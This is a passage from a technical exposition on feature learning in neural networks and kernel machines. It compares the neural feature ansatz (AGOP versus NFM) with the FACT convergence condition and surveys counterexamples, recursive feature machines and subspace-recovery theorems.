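Nonlinear activations cause a deeper problem, because the linear proof needs the whole matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ to stay constant during training. According to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026), even the difference between the total squared weights of adjacent layers stays constant only if zσ′(z) − σ(z) is zero for the activation function σ. This is true of linear and ReLU activations but not of the hyperbolic tangent. With ReLU, the difference between squared incoming and outgoing weights stays constant for each hidden unit, but the whole matrix need not.

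Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, examines what remains of the linear result. He asks only whether the NFM and the AGOP share eigenvectors, which every version of the ansatz implies. His exact formula traces any mismatch to four sources:

- mismatch passed down from the next layer
- imbalance between adjacent layers
- variation in the output's sensitivity from one input to another
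- the effect of the activation function, which switches hidden units on and off or rescales their slopes

In a balanced linear network all four are zero. In a nonlinear network they need not be, and Nyström shows that gradient flow alone does not force them to shrink. In his experiments, the prediction error fell about a thousandfold without a matching fall in the conflict between the activations and the weights. In the middle layers of deeper networks, the mismatch from the next layer and the effect of imbalance largely cancelled each other. A good match in such a layer can therefore come from two large mismatches that offset each other. He concludes that alignment is not a universal consequence of training. (The next section covers specific networks in which the ansatz fails.)

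### Why early weight changes align

Beaglehole and colleagues avoid many of these obstacles by analysing the start of training. Their centred correlation compares DᵀD with DᵀKD, where D is the change in the weights. It uses the current K, so it measures whether the learned changes point in directions to which the output is sensitive.

For training example i, let kᵢ be the column of the output's slopes with respect to the values that the hidden units receive, and let eᵢ be the slope of the training error with respect to the output. Gradient flow changes the weights at the rate

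dW/dt = −Σᵢ eᵢkᵢxᵢᵀ.

K is the average of kᵢkᵢᵀ, so the weight changes are built from the same vectors kᵢ as K. If the output is very sensitive to a hidden direction, that direction receives large changes and has a large entry in K. This central part of the explanation holds for any differentiable network.

At the start D is zero, and after a short time t it is approximately t times dW/dt. Let T be the table of inner products between the columns, with Tᵢⱼ = kᵢ · kⱼ. Then, for n training examples,

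DᵀD ≈ t² Σᵢⱼ eᵢeⱼ Tᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ

DᵀKD ≈ (t²/n) Σᵢⱼ eᵢeⱼ (T²)ᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ.

Apart from a constant, the two expressions differ only in that the second contains T² instead of T. T² has the same eigenvectors as T but gives more weight to the leading ones. Suppose there are two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal error slopes, and T has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Then T² has 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere, and the centred correlation is 0.98. The correlation would be exactly 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues of T were equal.

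Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the correlation of these two leading terms approaches 1 in one high-dimensional setting. The network has a single, infinitely wide hidden layer and initially outputs zero, and the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere. The number of examples must grow somewhat faster than the input dimension, but more slowly than its square. They also restrict the smoothness of the activation function and the size of the labels.

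In this setting every entry of T is roughly the same positive number, so both expressions reduce to multiples of vvᵀ, where v = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is the same label-weighted sum as in the one-step proof of Radhakrishnan and colleagues. The theorem therefore also requires the target to have a linear component, because otherwise v would be mostly noise. The ring task is a sum of products and has no linear component, so the theorem does not cover the example with the most striking measured alignment. The theorem also applies only to the instant training begins.

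Gradient descent does not guarantee early alignment on all data. Beaglehole and colleagues constructed a dataset to prevent it in a network with quadratic activations. A minority of the examples have label 1 and strongly correlated inputs, while the rest have labels near zero and inputs with the opposite pattern. The examples with labels near zero hardly affect the first weight updates, but they count fully in the average that defines K. As the minority became smaller, the correlation between the two leading terms fell, closely matching predictions from random matrix theory.

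### A training rule that strengthens alignment

If learned changes align with K while random starting weights do not, making the changes larger relative to the starting weights should improve the overall match. Beaglehole and colleagues designed a training rule, Speed Limited Optimization, to do this:

W_ℓ ← W_ℓ − η C_ℓ ∇L / ‖∇L‖,

where ∇L is the gradient of the training error with respect to layer ℓ's weights. Dividing by its size means that each layer moves a fixed distance at every step, set by the constant C_ℓ, however small the error becomes. A layer with a large constant has to move far from its starting point.

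They tested the rule on the ring task, using a network with two hidden ReLU layers. They set the constant to 500 for the first layer and 0.002 for the others, so the first layer moved 250,000 times as far per step. Both the centred and the ordinary correlation ended close to 1, regardless of the scale of the starting weights.

The researchers judged the learned features by comparing both matrices with the EGOP of the true function, which is known for this task. After standard training from large starting weights, the NFM still looked like the identity matrix, and the AGOP showed only a faint trace of the five relevant inputs. With the new rule and the same starting scale, both matrices were much closer to the EGOP. They also report that applying the rule to underperforming layers can improve the accuracy of deeper networks on new data.

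This intervenes on training itself, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation in a finished network. But the rule changes more than the alignment. It forces the first layer to learn far more than it otherwise would, which might improve the features even if alignment were only a by-product. It also almost freezes the later layers, which brings the network close to the setting of the early proofs, where only the first layer trains. Beaglehole and colleagues suggest that nearly freezing the later layers contributes to the rule's success, because K then changes slowly and the first layer has time to align with it.

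## Counterexamples to the ansatz and a rival formula

The proofs in the previous section cover simplified networks and don't rule out an ordinary nonlinear network that fits its data but violates the ansatz. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* gives an example of such a network with only two hidden units.

### A perfect fit that breaks the ansatz

Suppose the target is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and the inputs fall in each of the four quadrants equally often. A network with two hidden ReLU units and no bias terms can compute this function exactly. Each unit takes one input with weight 1, and the output is the sum of the two units. W and the NFM are then both the identity matrix.

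The slope for each input is 1 when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. Each input is positive half the time, and both are positive a quarter of the time. The AGOP therefore has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. Its eigenvalues are 3/4 along (1, 1)/√2 and 1/4 along (1, −1)/√2. Raising them to a positive power s never makes them equal, as the identity's eigenvalues are, so no positive power of the AGOP is proportional to the identity.

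Choosing other weights for this network does not avoid the problem. The target has kinks along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and a ReLU unit without a bias has its kink along the line perpendicular to its weight vector, so the two units' weight vectors must lie along the two axes. The only other possible change is to multiply a unit's incoming weights by some factor and divide its outgoing weight by the same factor. This keeps the NFM diagonal, while every positive power of the AGOP has non-zero entries off the diagonal, so any training method that makes this network fit the function exactly must violate the ansatz.

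W is the identity here, so K, the AGOP with respect to the hidden units' preactivations, equals G. In the preprint's Theorem 1, the off-diagonal entries of K vanish because the weights above the first layer are assumed to be random with mean zero. In this network both output weights are 1, so the two units' slopes never have opposite signs, and their average product, which is the off-diagonal entry of K, is 1/4. The proofs for linear networks also do not apply, because they require W₁W₁ᵀ to equal W₂ᵀW₂. Here W₁W₁ᵀ is the identity, while every entry of W₂ᵀW₂ is 1. Each unit is balanced on its own, since the diagonals agree, but the off-diagonal entries differ.

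The usual correlation scores would not reveal the violation. The cosine score is 0.89 with s = 1 and 0.97 with s = 1/2. The Pearson correlation with s = 1 is exactly 1, because 4G is the identity matrix with 1 added to every entry, and a constant offset does not affect Pearson correlation.

Wider networks have more freedom to satisfy the ansatz. Tansley and colleagues add a third unit that takes x₁ + x₂ as input and has an output weight of zero. The NFM then has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so the ansatz holds exactly with s = 1, even though the new unit doesn't affect the network's output. Weight decay would tend to remove such a unit, because the gradient of the training error with respect to its incoming weights is zero.

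A further example in the same paper concerns the link between the AGOP and good predictions. The target is

(1/n) cos(n²x₁) + x₂,

which adds to x₂ a ripple of height 1/n with slopes as large as n. With n = 10 and x₁ spread evenly between −π and π, the target's EGOP is diag(50, 1). The model f(x) = x₂ ignores the ripple and is never wrong by more than 0.1, but its AGOP is diag(0, 1), and the cosine between the two matrices is only 0.02. Conversely, adding a large constant to a perfect model ruins its predictions without changing its AGOP. Two accurate models therefore need not have similar AGOPs unless their slopes are also close.

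### The condition at the end of training

Researchers arrived at the ansatz by observing trained networks. *FACT*, the 2026 conference version of a preprint by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, starts instead from a condition that must hold when training stops.

Let hᵢ be the layer's input for training example i and ℓᵢ the loss on that example. Training with weight decay minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

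where θ contains all the network's weights. Let uᵢ be the column of slopes of ℓᵢ with respect to Whᵢ, the values that the hidden units receive. The derivative of the whole expression with respect to W is (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢhᵢᵀ + λW. At a critical point this derivative is zero, so the pull of the loss exactly balances the decay:

λW = −(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢhᵢᵀ.

Now multiply both sides on the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀuᵢ is ∇ₕℓᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. Dividing by λ gives the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT):

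WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ ∇ₕℓᵢ hᵢᵀ.

A model with a single weight shows why the formula needs the minus sign. Let f = wh, with one example that has h = 1 and label 1, the loss ½(1 − f)², and λ = 1/4. Training ends at w = 0.8 because weight decay keeps w below 1, the value that would fit the label exactly. Raising h would reduce the loss, so the gradient with respect to h is negative: −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16. With the minus sign, the right-hand side is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, which equals w².

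The theorem holds for any depth, activation function and differentiable loss, provided that the weight decay is positive and the network uses W only to multiply the layer's input. Only W has to be at a critical point, which doesn't have to be a minimum. Unlike the ansatz, the formula is an equality, with no constant of proportionality and no power to choose. In the paper's tests on linear networks with two to seven layers, the AGOP needed a different power at each depth, whereas the new matrix had a cosine score of at least 0.999 in every test.

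Boix-Adsera and colleagues describe the theorem as a straightforward modification of the stationarity conditions, and it holds at bad critical points as well as good ones. For example, if all the weights of a ReLU network without biases are zero, both sides of the theorem's equation are zero, even though the network has learned nothing. A close match between the FACT matrix and the NFM therefore confirms that training has converged, but it is not independent evidence about how the network learned.

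### Slopes, errors and activations

For a network with one output, ∇ₕℓᵢ is the output's gradient ∇ₕfᵢ multiplied by eᵢ, the slope of the loss with respect to the output. With squared loss, eᵢ is the prediction minus the label, up to a constant. The two matrices are then

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₕfᵢ (∇ₕfᵢ)ᵀ

FACT = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₕfᵢ (−eᵢhᵢ/λ)ᵀ.

The AGOP averages the outer product of each gradient with itself, while FACT uses the outer product of the gradient with the layer's input, weighted by the remaining error. An example that the network fits perfectly therefore adds nothing to FACT, even if the gradient there is large. Weight decay normally prevents a perfect fit, and as its strength λ decreases, the errors eᵢ shrink too, so the ratio eᵢ/λ need not vanish. Unlike the AGOP, FACT is guaranteed to be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues only at a critical point.

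The two matrices can agree only if the error-weighted inputs, taken together, do much the same work as the gradients. Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain when this happens in kernel machines whose similarity function has the form k(xᵀMz). With squared loss and a small penalty on the fit, the error on each training point is −nλ times that point's weight αᵢ in the prediction. The λ in FACT then cancels. Let P be the table with entries Pᵢⱼ = k′(xᵢᵀMxⱼ), where k′ is the derivative of k. For a single output, their formulas become

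FACT · M = Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ Pᵢⱼ (Mxᵢ)(Mxⱼ)ᵀ

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ (P²)ᵢⱼ (Mxᵢ)(Mxⱼ)ᵀ.

Apart from a constant, the formulas differ only in that one contains P and the other P². Beaglehole and colleagues' analysis of early training ended with the same kind of difference, between T and T². In both cases, the two expressions are proportional if all the non-zero eigenvalues of the matrix are equal.

This also explains the square root that many recursive feature machines use. When the FACT condition holds, FACT equals M, so FACT · M is M². If the AGOP is proportional to M², then M is proportional to the square root of the AGOP.

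The paper tests the explanation on addition modulo 61. After training, a straight line fitted to the entries of P and P²/n for pairs of training points had an R² of 0.987. This is good evidence for the explanation in that kernel machine on that task. The paper presents the argument as an explanation of why the ansatz usually holds in neural networks, but the algebra covers only inner-product kernels, which excludes even the Laplace kernel of the original RFM.

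### A dataset that separates the formulas

The same paper constructs a case in which the two matrices differ almost completely. The target is τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄ for a small positive τ, and the network has one hidden layer of at least seven units with activation t². Nearly all the data consist of the single point (1, 1, 0, 0). The remaining fraction p consists of points whose coordinates are drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2.

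At the common point, the target has slope τ along x₁ and x₂ and slope zero along x₃ and x₄. The AGOP averages over the data, so if p is small enough, x₁ and x₂ dominate it. The network must still learn x₃x₄ to fit the rare points, which takes much larger weights than learning τx₁x₂.

A unit with an incoming weight vector of norm r and output weight a makes a contribution proportional to ar². For a contribution of size c, minimizing a² + r² makes r² proportional to c^(2/3). The values below use τ = 0.02 and p = 0.00001, as in the paper's experiment, and assume an exact fit with the smallest possible weights.

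| | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ and x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared slope | 0.0004 | 0.000017 |
| Squared amplification, relative to x₃ and x₄ | 0.07 | 1 |

The output is about 24 times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₃ in mean squared slope, but the layer amplifies x₃ about 14 times as much as x₁ in squared length. Boix-Adsera and colleagues prove that, for any power s, one can choose τ, p and λ to make the cosine score at the minimum of the loss arbitrarily close to zero. They also trained a network with ten hidden units for a million steps and found that the cosine with the NFM was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

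FACT gives the rare points the right influence because the network's larger errors on them offset their small number. Each rare point contributes little to the average loss, so training stops while the network is still noticeably wrong on these points.

The nonlinearity alone does not cause this failure. If the four inputs were independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the AGOP of the target would be proportional to diag(τ², τ², 1, 1) and the NFM of the smallest exact weights to diag(τ^(2/3), τ^(2/3), 1, 1). The ansatz would hold exactly with s = 1/3. The counterexample works because the points that determine the weights are almost absent from the average that defines the AGOP. Beaglehole and colleagues exploited the same weakness with an artificial dataset in which a small minority of examples drove the early weight updates.

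Both counterexamples satisfy or nearly satisfy Nyström's weaker condition that the NFM and the AGOP share eigenvectors. The two-unit ReLU network satisfies it exactly, because every direction is an eigenvector of the identity. In the quadratic network, the smallest exact weights amplify x₁ and x₂ equally, so (1, 1, 0, 0) is an eigenvector of the NFM, and it is almost exactly the AGOP's top eigenvector. The ansatz fails in these cases because it predicts the wrong amount of amplification for each direction.

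### Tests on trained networks

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also compared the formulas on ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with squared loss and PyTorch's default starting weights. They trained each network until the loss on a batch was at most 0.001. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each matrix with the first layer's NFM.

| Matrix | MNIST, 1,000 images | MNIST, 60,000 images | CIFAR-10, λ = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, λ = 0.0001 |
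|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | 0.890 | 0.999 | 0.830 | 0.896 |
| FACT, made symmetric | 0.956 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Square root of AGOP | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.793 | 0.722 |
| Square root of loss-gradient version | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.797 | 0.714 |

The symmetric version is the square root of FACT · FACTᵀ, which also equals the NFM at a critical point. The last row shows an alternative ansatz by Ziyin and colleagues (2025), which replaces the output's gradients in the AGOP with gradients of the loss. Its scores are within about 0.01 of the AGOP's, so correlations of this kind cannot distinguish the two.

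FACT scores higher in every column except the first, where only its symmetric version does. It would score 1 at exact convergence, so the networks with scores of 0.830 and 0.896 on CIFAR-10 had not fully converged. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the ansatz because it covers only the powers 1 and 1/2. The power 1/2 did better, but the theory of linear networks suggests a smaller power for networks this deep.

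### A feature machine without the AGOP

The researchers then built a recursive feature machine that uses FACT in place of the AGOP. After each kernel fit, it replaces M with the symmetric version of FACT. A more stable variant takes a kind of geometric average of FACT and the previous M.

On 120 of the tabular classification datasets from the original RFM benchmark, the basic version had an average accuracy of 85.22%, the AGOP version 85.10%, the averaged variant 84.99%, and the Laplace kernel alone 83.71%. The differences between the feature-learning methods are too small to favour any of them.

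Sparse parity is a harder test of finding relevant inputs. Each example has 50 inputs, each with one of two possible values, one positive and one negative. The label depends on whether the product of k particular inputs is positive, so no single input predicts it. With a Gaussian kernel and five rounds, both machines learned the task for k = 2, 3 and 4 from 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples respectively. Their feature matrices were nearly the same and highlighted only the k relevant inputs. With half the data for k = 4, the FACT machine went through an abrupt transition like the one in a neural network with one hidden layer.

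For addition modulo 61, both machines trained on half of the pairs for 75 rounds. Both grokked, reached 100% test accuracy and learned blocks with the circulant pattern. According to the preprint by Boix-Adsera and colleagues, the values in the blocks differed even though both machines trained on the same pairs. This fits the earlier finding that random circulant features are enough.

These results weaken the case that RFMs provide for the AGOP as the mechanism of feature learning. RFMs show that the AGOP is sufficient for a kernel machine to learn these features, but a machine that never computes an AGOP also learns them. According to the paper, the original RFM works because its update approximates a step towards minimising the kernel machine's loss plus a penalty on the size of W.

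However, the FACT machine is less robust. Without averaging, it often failed to converge on modular arithmetic, and on sparse parity it became unstable if it kept running after solving the task.

### What defenders of the ansatz can reply

The AGOP needs only a differentiable predictor and a set of inputs. FACT also needs the labels, the loss function and the amount of weight decay, which someone studying a published model may not know. A simulation of a piston has an AGOP but no training loss, so FACT is undefined for it. The kernel formula narrows this gap a little by replacing the errors and λ with the weights αᵢ. The authors suggest that a similar step might work for neural networks.

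Defenders of the ansatz can also point to networks trained without weight decay. FACT is undefined for these networks because it divides by the weight decay coefficient, whereas balanced linear networks satisfy the ansatz throughout training. Even with weight decay, FACT applies only at the end of training. In the CIFAR-10 networks, its correlation with the NFM stayed low for most of training and then rose sharply to near 1, although the symmetric version did better before that rise. There is better evidence that the AGOP describes how features develop, since Beaglehole and colleagues found that early weight changes already align with the network's sensitivities.

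*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* describes learning that FACT would miss. Polar updates normally move the weights by a fixed distance at every step, so the weights keep moving even when the loss has stopped improving. In all 33 small-network configurations, the loss oscillated for thousands of steps while the AGOP's leading eigenvectors either matched the relevant subspace or moved closer to it. To test whether these directions were useful, the study projected the hidden weights onto them and refitted the output weights. This reduced the training loss by a factor of about 5 to 11 in the six cleanest ReLU configurations.

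This supports the AGOP as a measure of what a network has learned, but not the ansatz. The study also found that the AGOP can align with the relevant subspace even when the weights do not concentrate there, although this does not by itself contradict the ansatz.

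## When the AGOP provably finds the relevant directions

Whether the AGOP finds the directions that the true target depends on is a separate question from whether it matches a network's weights. This question also applies to models without layers of weights, such as kernel machines, and most of the proofs concern such models.

### The subspace identity

Suppose the target is a multi-index model, f(x) = g(Ux), where U has d columns, one per input, and r rows, one per relevant direction. The rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = Uᵀ∇g(Ux). Taking the outer product and averaging over the data gives the EGOP:

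E[∇f ∇fᵀ] = Uᵀ C U, where C = E[∇g ∇gᵀ].

If a direction v is perpendicular to every row of U, then Uv = 0, so the EGOP gives no weight to irrelevant directions.

The AGOP finds all r relevant directions if the r × r matrix C has full rank. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain why this normally holds in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*. If C lacked full rank, the mean squared slope of g would be zero along some direction, so g would be flat along it wherever there are data. If the inputs can fall anywhere, g would then not depend on that direction, and a U with fewer rows would describe the same target.

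The condition on the inputs matters. For example, the EGOP misses the saturated function in the section on masking because all the data lie on the function's flat parts.

Because the EGOP averages squared slopes, it finds directions that some other methods miss. Two examples are the functions z² and z³ of a single standard normal input z. Sliced inverse regression, which compares the average input at different output values, misses z² because z and −z give the same output. A method based on average second derivatives finds z² but misses z³, whose second derivative, 6z, averages zero. The EGOP finds both, since their mean squared slopes are 4 and 27.

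### Estimating the matrix from limited data

The identity concerns the true function, which has to be estimated. A model can predict accurately and still have inaccurate gradients, as in the previous section's example of a small, steep ripple.

Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating slopes without fitting a model. They use Stein's lemma, which states that if Z is normally distributed around a centre θ with standard deviation h in every direction, then

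E[f(Z)(Z − θ)] = h² E[∇f(Z)].

For f(z) = z² and θ = 1, both sides equal 2h². The left side contains only inputs and outputs, so one can estimate the average gradient near θ directly from labelled data. The method has four steps:

1. Draw many random centres and give each its own share of the data.
2. Around each centre, weight the data points so that they represent a normal distribution there.
3. Use Stein's lemma to estimate the average gradient twice, from separate halves of that share.
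4. Average the outer products of the paired estimates over all centres, and take the top eigenvectors.

Multiplying two independent estimates prevents the noise in a single estimate from being squared and added to the matrix. The result is a smoothed version of the EGOP. It provably has the same relevant subspace as the EGOP, so the smoothing hides no relevant direction.

The error in the estimated subspace shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Earlier gradient-based methods generally had guaranteed rates that became slower as the number of relevant directions grew. At a rate of n^(−1/10), halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data.

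The error bound with the faster rate also grows with the number of input variables, d. For a polynomial of degree m with standard normal inputs, it grows as d^m, so the required sample size grows as d^(2m). Doubling d for a quadratic function therefore requires 16 times as much data. The method also requires the probability density of the inputs, which one may have to estimate from unlabelled examples.

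### Finding directions before predicting well

An RFM uses the slopes of a fitted model, so its success depends on whether those slopes are informative. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, prove that they can be, even when the model predicts badly. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each of the d inputs is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability.
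- The target is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of directions, and the labels include normally distributed noise.
- The kernel is a smooth function of the inner product of two inputs, and the fit may include a small penalty.
- The number of examples is n = d^(p+δ), where p is a whole number and δ is between 0 and 1.

Since the square of every input is 1, any function of these inputs is a sum of products of distinct inputs. The degree of each product is the number of inputs in it. Earlier work showed that, with this many examples, kernel regression learns only the part of the target with degree p or less. The new theorem shows that the AGOP of the fitted model approaches the AGOP of this low-degree part as d grows. So if the low-degree part varies along all r relevant directions, the span of the top r eigenvectors approaches the relevant subspace, no matter how much of the target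 the model has not learned.

For example, let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be perpendicular combinations of the inputs, each spread over many of them. The table shows which directions the AGOP of a single kernel fit recovers in the limit of large d.

| Target | n between d and d² | n between d² and d³ | n between d³ and d⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + (z₁⁴ − 6z₁² + 3)/√24 | z₁ | z₁ | z₁ |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ | only z₁ + z₂ | both | both |
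| z₁z₂ + ½(z₁² − 1)(z₂² − 1) | none | both | both |
| z₁z₂z₃ | none | none | all three |

The first target has degree 4, so ordinary kernel regression needs on the order of d⁴ examples to predict it accurately, or 100 million when d = 100. With d^1.5 examples, or 1,000, the linear term is enough to identify the only relevant direction, but the model does not learn the second term, which accounts for about half of the target's variance.

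The linear part of the second target, z₁ + z₂, has the same gradient everywhere, so its AGOP has only one non-zero eigenvalue. The same is true of every linear function with one output. With fewer than d² examples, the theorem therefore cannot guarantee more than one direction from the first fit.

Zhu and colleagues tested the first and third targets with 100 inputs. As they added data, the angle between the top eigenvectors and the relevant subspace became small while the test error was still relatively large. Up to five further rounds of an RFM then substantially reduced both the angle and the error.

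These experiments matter because the theorem's guarantee is weak for 100 inputs. Even at the most favourable sample size, its bound on the error in the AGOP shrinks no faster than about d^(−1/4), where d is the number of inputs. For d = 100, this is 0.32 before constant factors.

The theorem also requires each relevant direction to be spread over enough inputs. Suppose the target is z₁² and z₁ is the first input. Its square is always 1, so the target is constant and no amount of data could show that z₁ matters. If z₁ is instead the sum of all 100 inputs divided by 10, then z₁² contains a product for every pair of inputs. The AGOP of this sum of products has an eigenvalue of 3.92 along z₁ and 0.0004 in every other direction. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since the researchers report that recovery works more broadly in their experiments than the theorem guarantees. Some of those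 experiments used directions with only about four inputs each.

The first RFM update provably stretches the relevant directions relative to the others, by a factor that grows with d. There is only a conjecture about how much this improves the predictions of the second fit.

### Two relevant inputs among many

Targets that depend on a few individual inputs violate the spreading condition, but an earlier result covers them. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2025) analyses a variant of the RFM that keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP and draws new data in every round. The variant also adds a small constant to each diagonal entry, because an input that scored zero once would otherwise have no influence in any later round.

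The targets x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ each depend on two of 500 inputs. Their EGOPs are diag(2, 1, 0, …, 0) and diag(1, 1, 0, …, 0), so both matrices identify the right inputs, but the targets differ in how easily a model can learn them.

For the target x₁ + x₁x₂, a few hundred examples are enough for the first fit to detect the linear effect of x₁. The algorithm then gives x₁ more weight, which makes examples with different values of x₁ less similar under the kernel. The target is 1 + x₂ when x₁ = 1 and −1 − x₂ when x₁ = −1. Within each group, x₂ has a linear effect, which the next fit can detect.

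The other target, x₁x₂, is a parity, so neither input alone affects the average label. When data are scarce, the first fit captures almost no signal from either input, so its AGOP does not help the next round.

Leap complexity measures this difference. It is the largest number of new inputs that any term of the polynomial introduces when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for x₁ + x₁x₂ and k for a parity of k inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that slightly more than d^(k−1/2) examples per round are enough to learn a target with leap complexity k in a fixed number of rounds, if few inputs are relevant. Ignoring constants, for d = 500 inputs this is about 22 examples when k = 1, 11,000 when k = 2 and 5.6 million when k = 3.

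In their experiments on x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ with 200 inputs, the kernel fit's slopes already distinguished the three relevant inputs from the rest with about 24 examples, although its predictions were still poor with 40,000. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ with 500 inputs, the first fit found only x₁ and x₂, and later rounds added x₃ and x₄ with about 270 new examples each.

The parity experiments of Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that these thresholds are only rough guides. Their AGOP machine learned parities of three and four inputs from about 28% and 6% of d^(k−1/2) examples, respectively. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a sufficient number of examples.

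Methods designed to find relevant directions can need much less data than the AGOP of a kernel fit. For normally distributed inputs, *The Generative Leap* (2025) gives an algorithm that needs on the order of d^(k*/2) + d examples, where k* depends on the target. Yuan and colleagues also cite a method that needs only about d examples. The advantage of the AGOP is that one can compute it from any trained differentiable model.

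### Linear machines and low-rank matrices

Theorems for linear models describe the whole sequence of updates, whereas those for nonlinear kernels mostly concern the first fit or require new data in every round. In a 2024 paper, Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied the use of linear RFMs to recover a matrix from a limited number of measurements, for example to fill in the missing entries of a table. They assume that the matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of the same few patterns.

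The paper shows that the linear RFM is a rewritten form of iteratively reweighted least squares, an established method for finding sparse or low-rank solutions. That method fits the data, then refits them with a larger penalty on the directions in which the current solution is small. In the linear RFM, a direction with a small AGOP eigenvalue receives little weight, so the next fit penalizes its use more heavily. The two procedures are the same because the AGOP of a linear predictor with coefficient matrix Z is ZᵀZ, up to a constant.

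An example with two unknown coefficients shows the effect. Suppose the only measurement is z₁ + 2z₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8). In this sparse version of the problem the AGOP is diagonal, with entries 0.16 and 0.64. If the RFM uses its square root, the next fit minimises z₁²/0.4 + z₂²/0.8. Successive solutions are

(0.40, 0.80), (0.22, 0.89), (0.12, 0.94), (0.06, 0.97), …

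and they approach (0, 1), which uses only the second input. This is correct if the true coefficients are (0, 1). But (2, 0) fits the measurement equally well and is just as sparse. If it were the truth, the RFM would still converge to (0, 1), because the first fit gave the second coefficient more weight.

The main theorem identifies where the algorithm can stop. Let s be the power of the AGOP that the RFM uses to measure distance. When s is below 1, every stopping point is a critical point of the problem of minimising

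Σⱼ σⱼ^(2−2s)

over all matrices that fit the measurements, where the σⱼ are the singular values of the matrix, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ. (The theorem adds a small constant to the eigenvalues to avoid dividing by zero.) With s = 1/2, the sum is the nuclear norm, a standard substitute for rank. With s = 1, logarithms replace the powers, which favours low rank more strongly.

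The paper's guarantee that linear RFMs recover low-rank matrices depends on the power s and the measurements. Existing convergence proofs carry over for s between 1/2 and 1, but a critical point need not be the true matrix. For tables with missing entries, the researchers only conjecture exact recovery without the added constant. In their experiments with such tables, s = 1 needed up to thousands fewer known entries than nuclear norm minimisation or a three-layer linear network. For sparse regression, s = 1/2 worked best.

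*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to noisy data. The targets are linear with several outputs, y = Ex plus noise, where E has low rank and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. With unlimited data, the first fit is E/(1 + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty on the coefficients. Its AGOP is proportional to EᵀE, so the first update finds the relevant subspace exactly, and later updates change only the weights of the directions within it.

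Finding the subspace does not make the coefficients exact. With λ = 0.3 and 0.04 added to the eigenvalues, the estimate of a slope of 1 is 0.77, 0.73 and 0.72 in the first three rounds and settles near 0.71. Cheng and colleagues prove that this bias is at most λ.

Cheng and colleagues prove that errors from limited data do not build up, even though each round reuses the same examples and inherits errors from the round before. With enough examples, the feature matrix stays within a constant times √(d/n) of its unlimited-data counterpart in every round, with high probability. The noise-sensitive RFMs in modular arithmetic also reused their data, but they used nonlinear kernels, which this theorem does not cover.

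The exact result also fails when the inputs are correlated. The penalty then shrinks some directions more than others, which can tilt the fitted slopes away from the relevant subspace, and later updates can rotate them further. For nonlinear models, the slopes change from one input to another, so the two averages that determine the linear calculation no longer determine the result. It is an open problem whether a nonlinear RFM that reuses its data also stays close to its ideal path.

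## The trace as an indicator of sensitivity

The eigenvectors of the AGOP show which directions a model responds to, and the trace, tr G, measures how strongly it responds overall. This single number is often enough to compare two networks or to follow one network through training.

### Response to random noise

As the first section noted, the trace equals the average squared size of the Jacobian. This is because the diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the squared lengths of the columns of J, which add up to its squared Frobenius norm, ‖J‖²_F:

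tr G = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖J(x⁽ⁱ⁾)‖²_F.

Now add independent, normally distributed noise with variance σ² to every input, and call the noise vector z. If the noise is weak, the output changes by about Jz, and the squared length of this change is zᵀJᵀJz. Products of two different noise entries average to zero, while each squared entry averages σ², so only the diagonal of JᵀJ contributes. Averaged over the noise and the data, the squared change in the output is

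E‖f(x + z) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ² tr G.

The function x₁² + 3x₂ from the first section has a trace of 13, so the formula estimates its mean squared change as 13σ². The exact value is 13σ² + 3σ⁴. The estimate is almost perfect at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 2 it is 52, while the exact value is 100.

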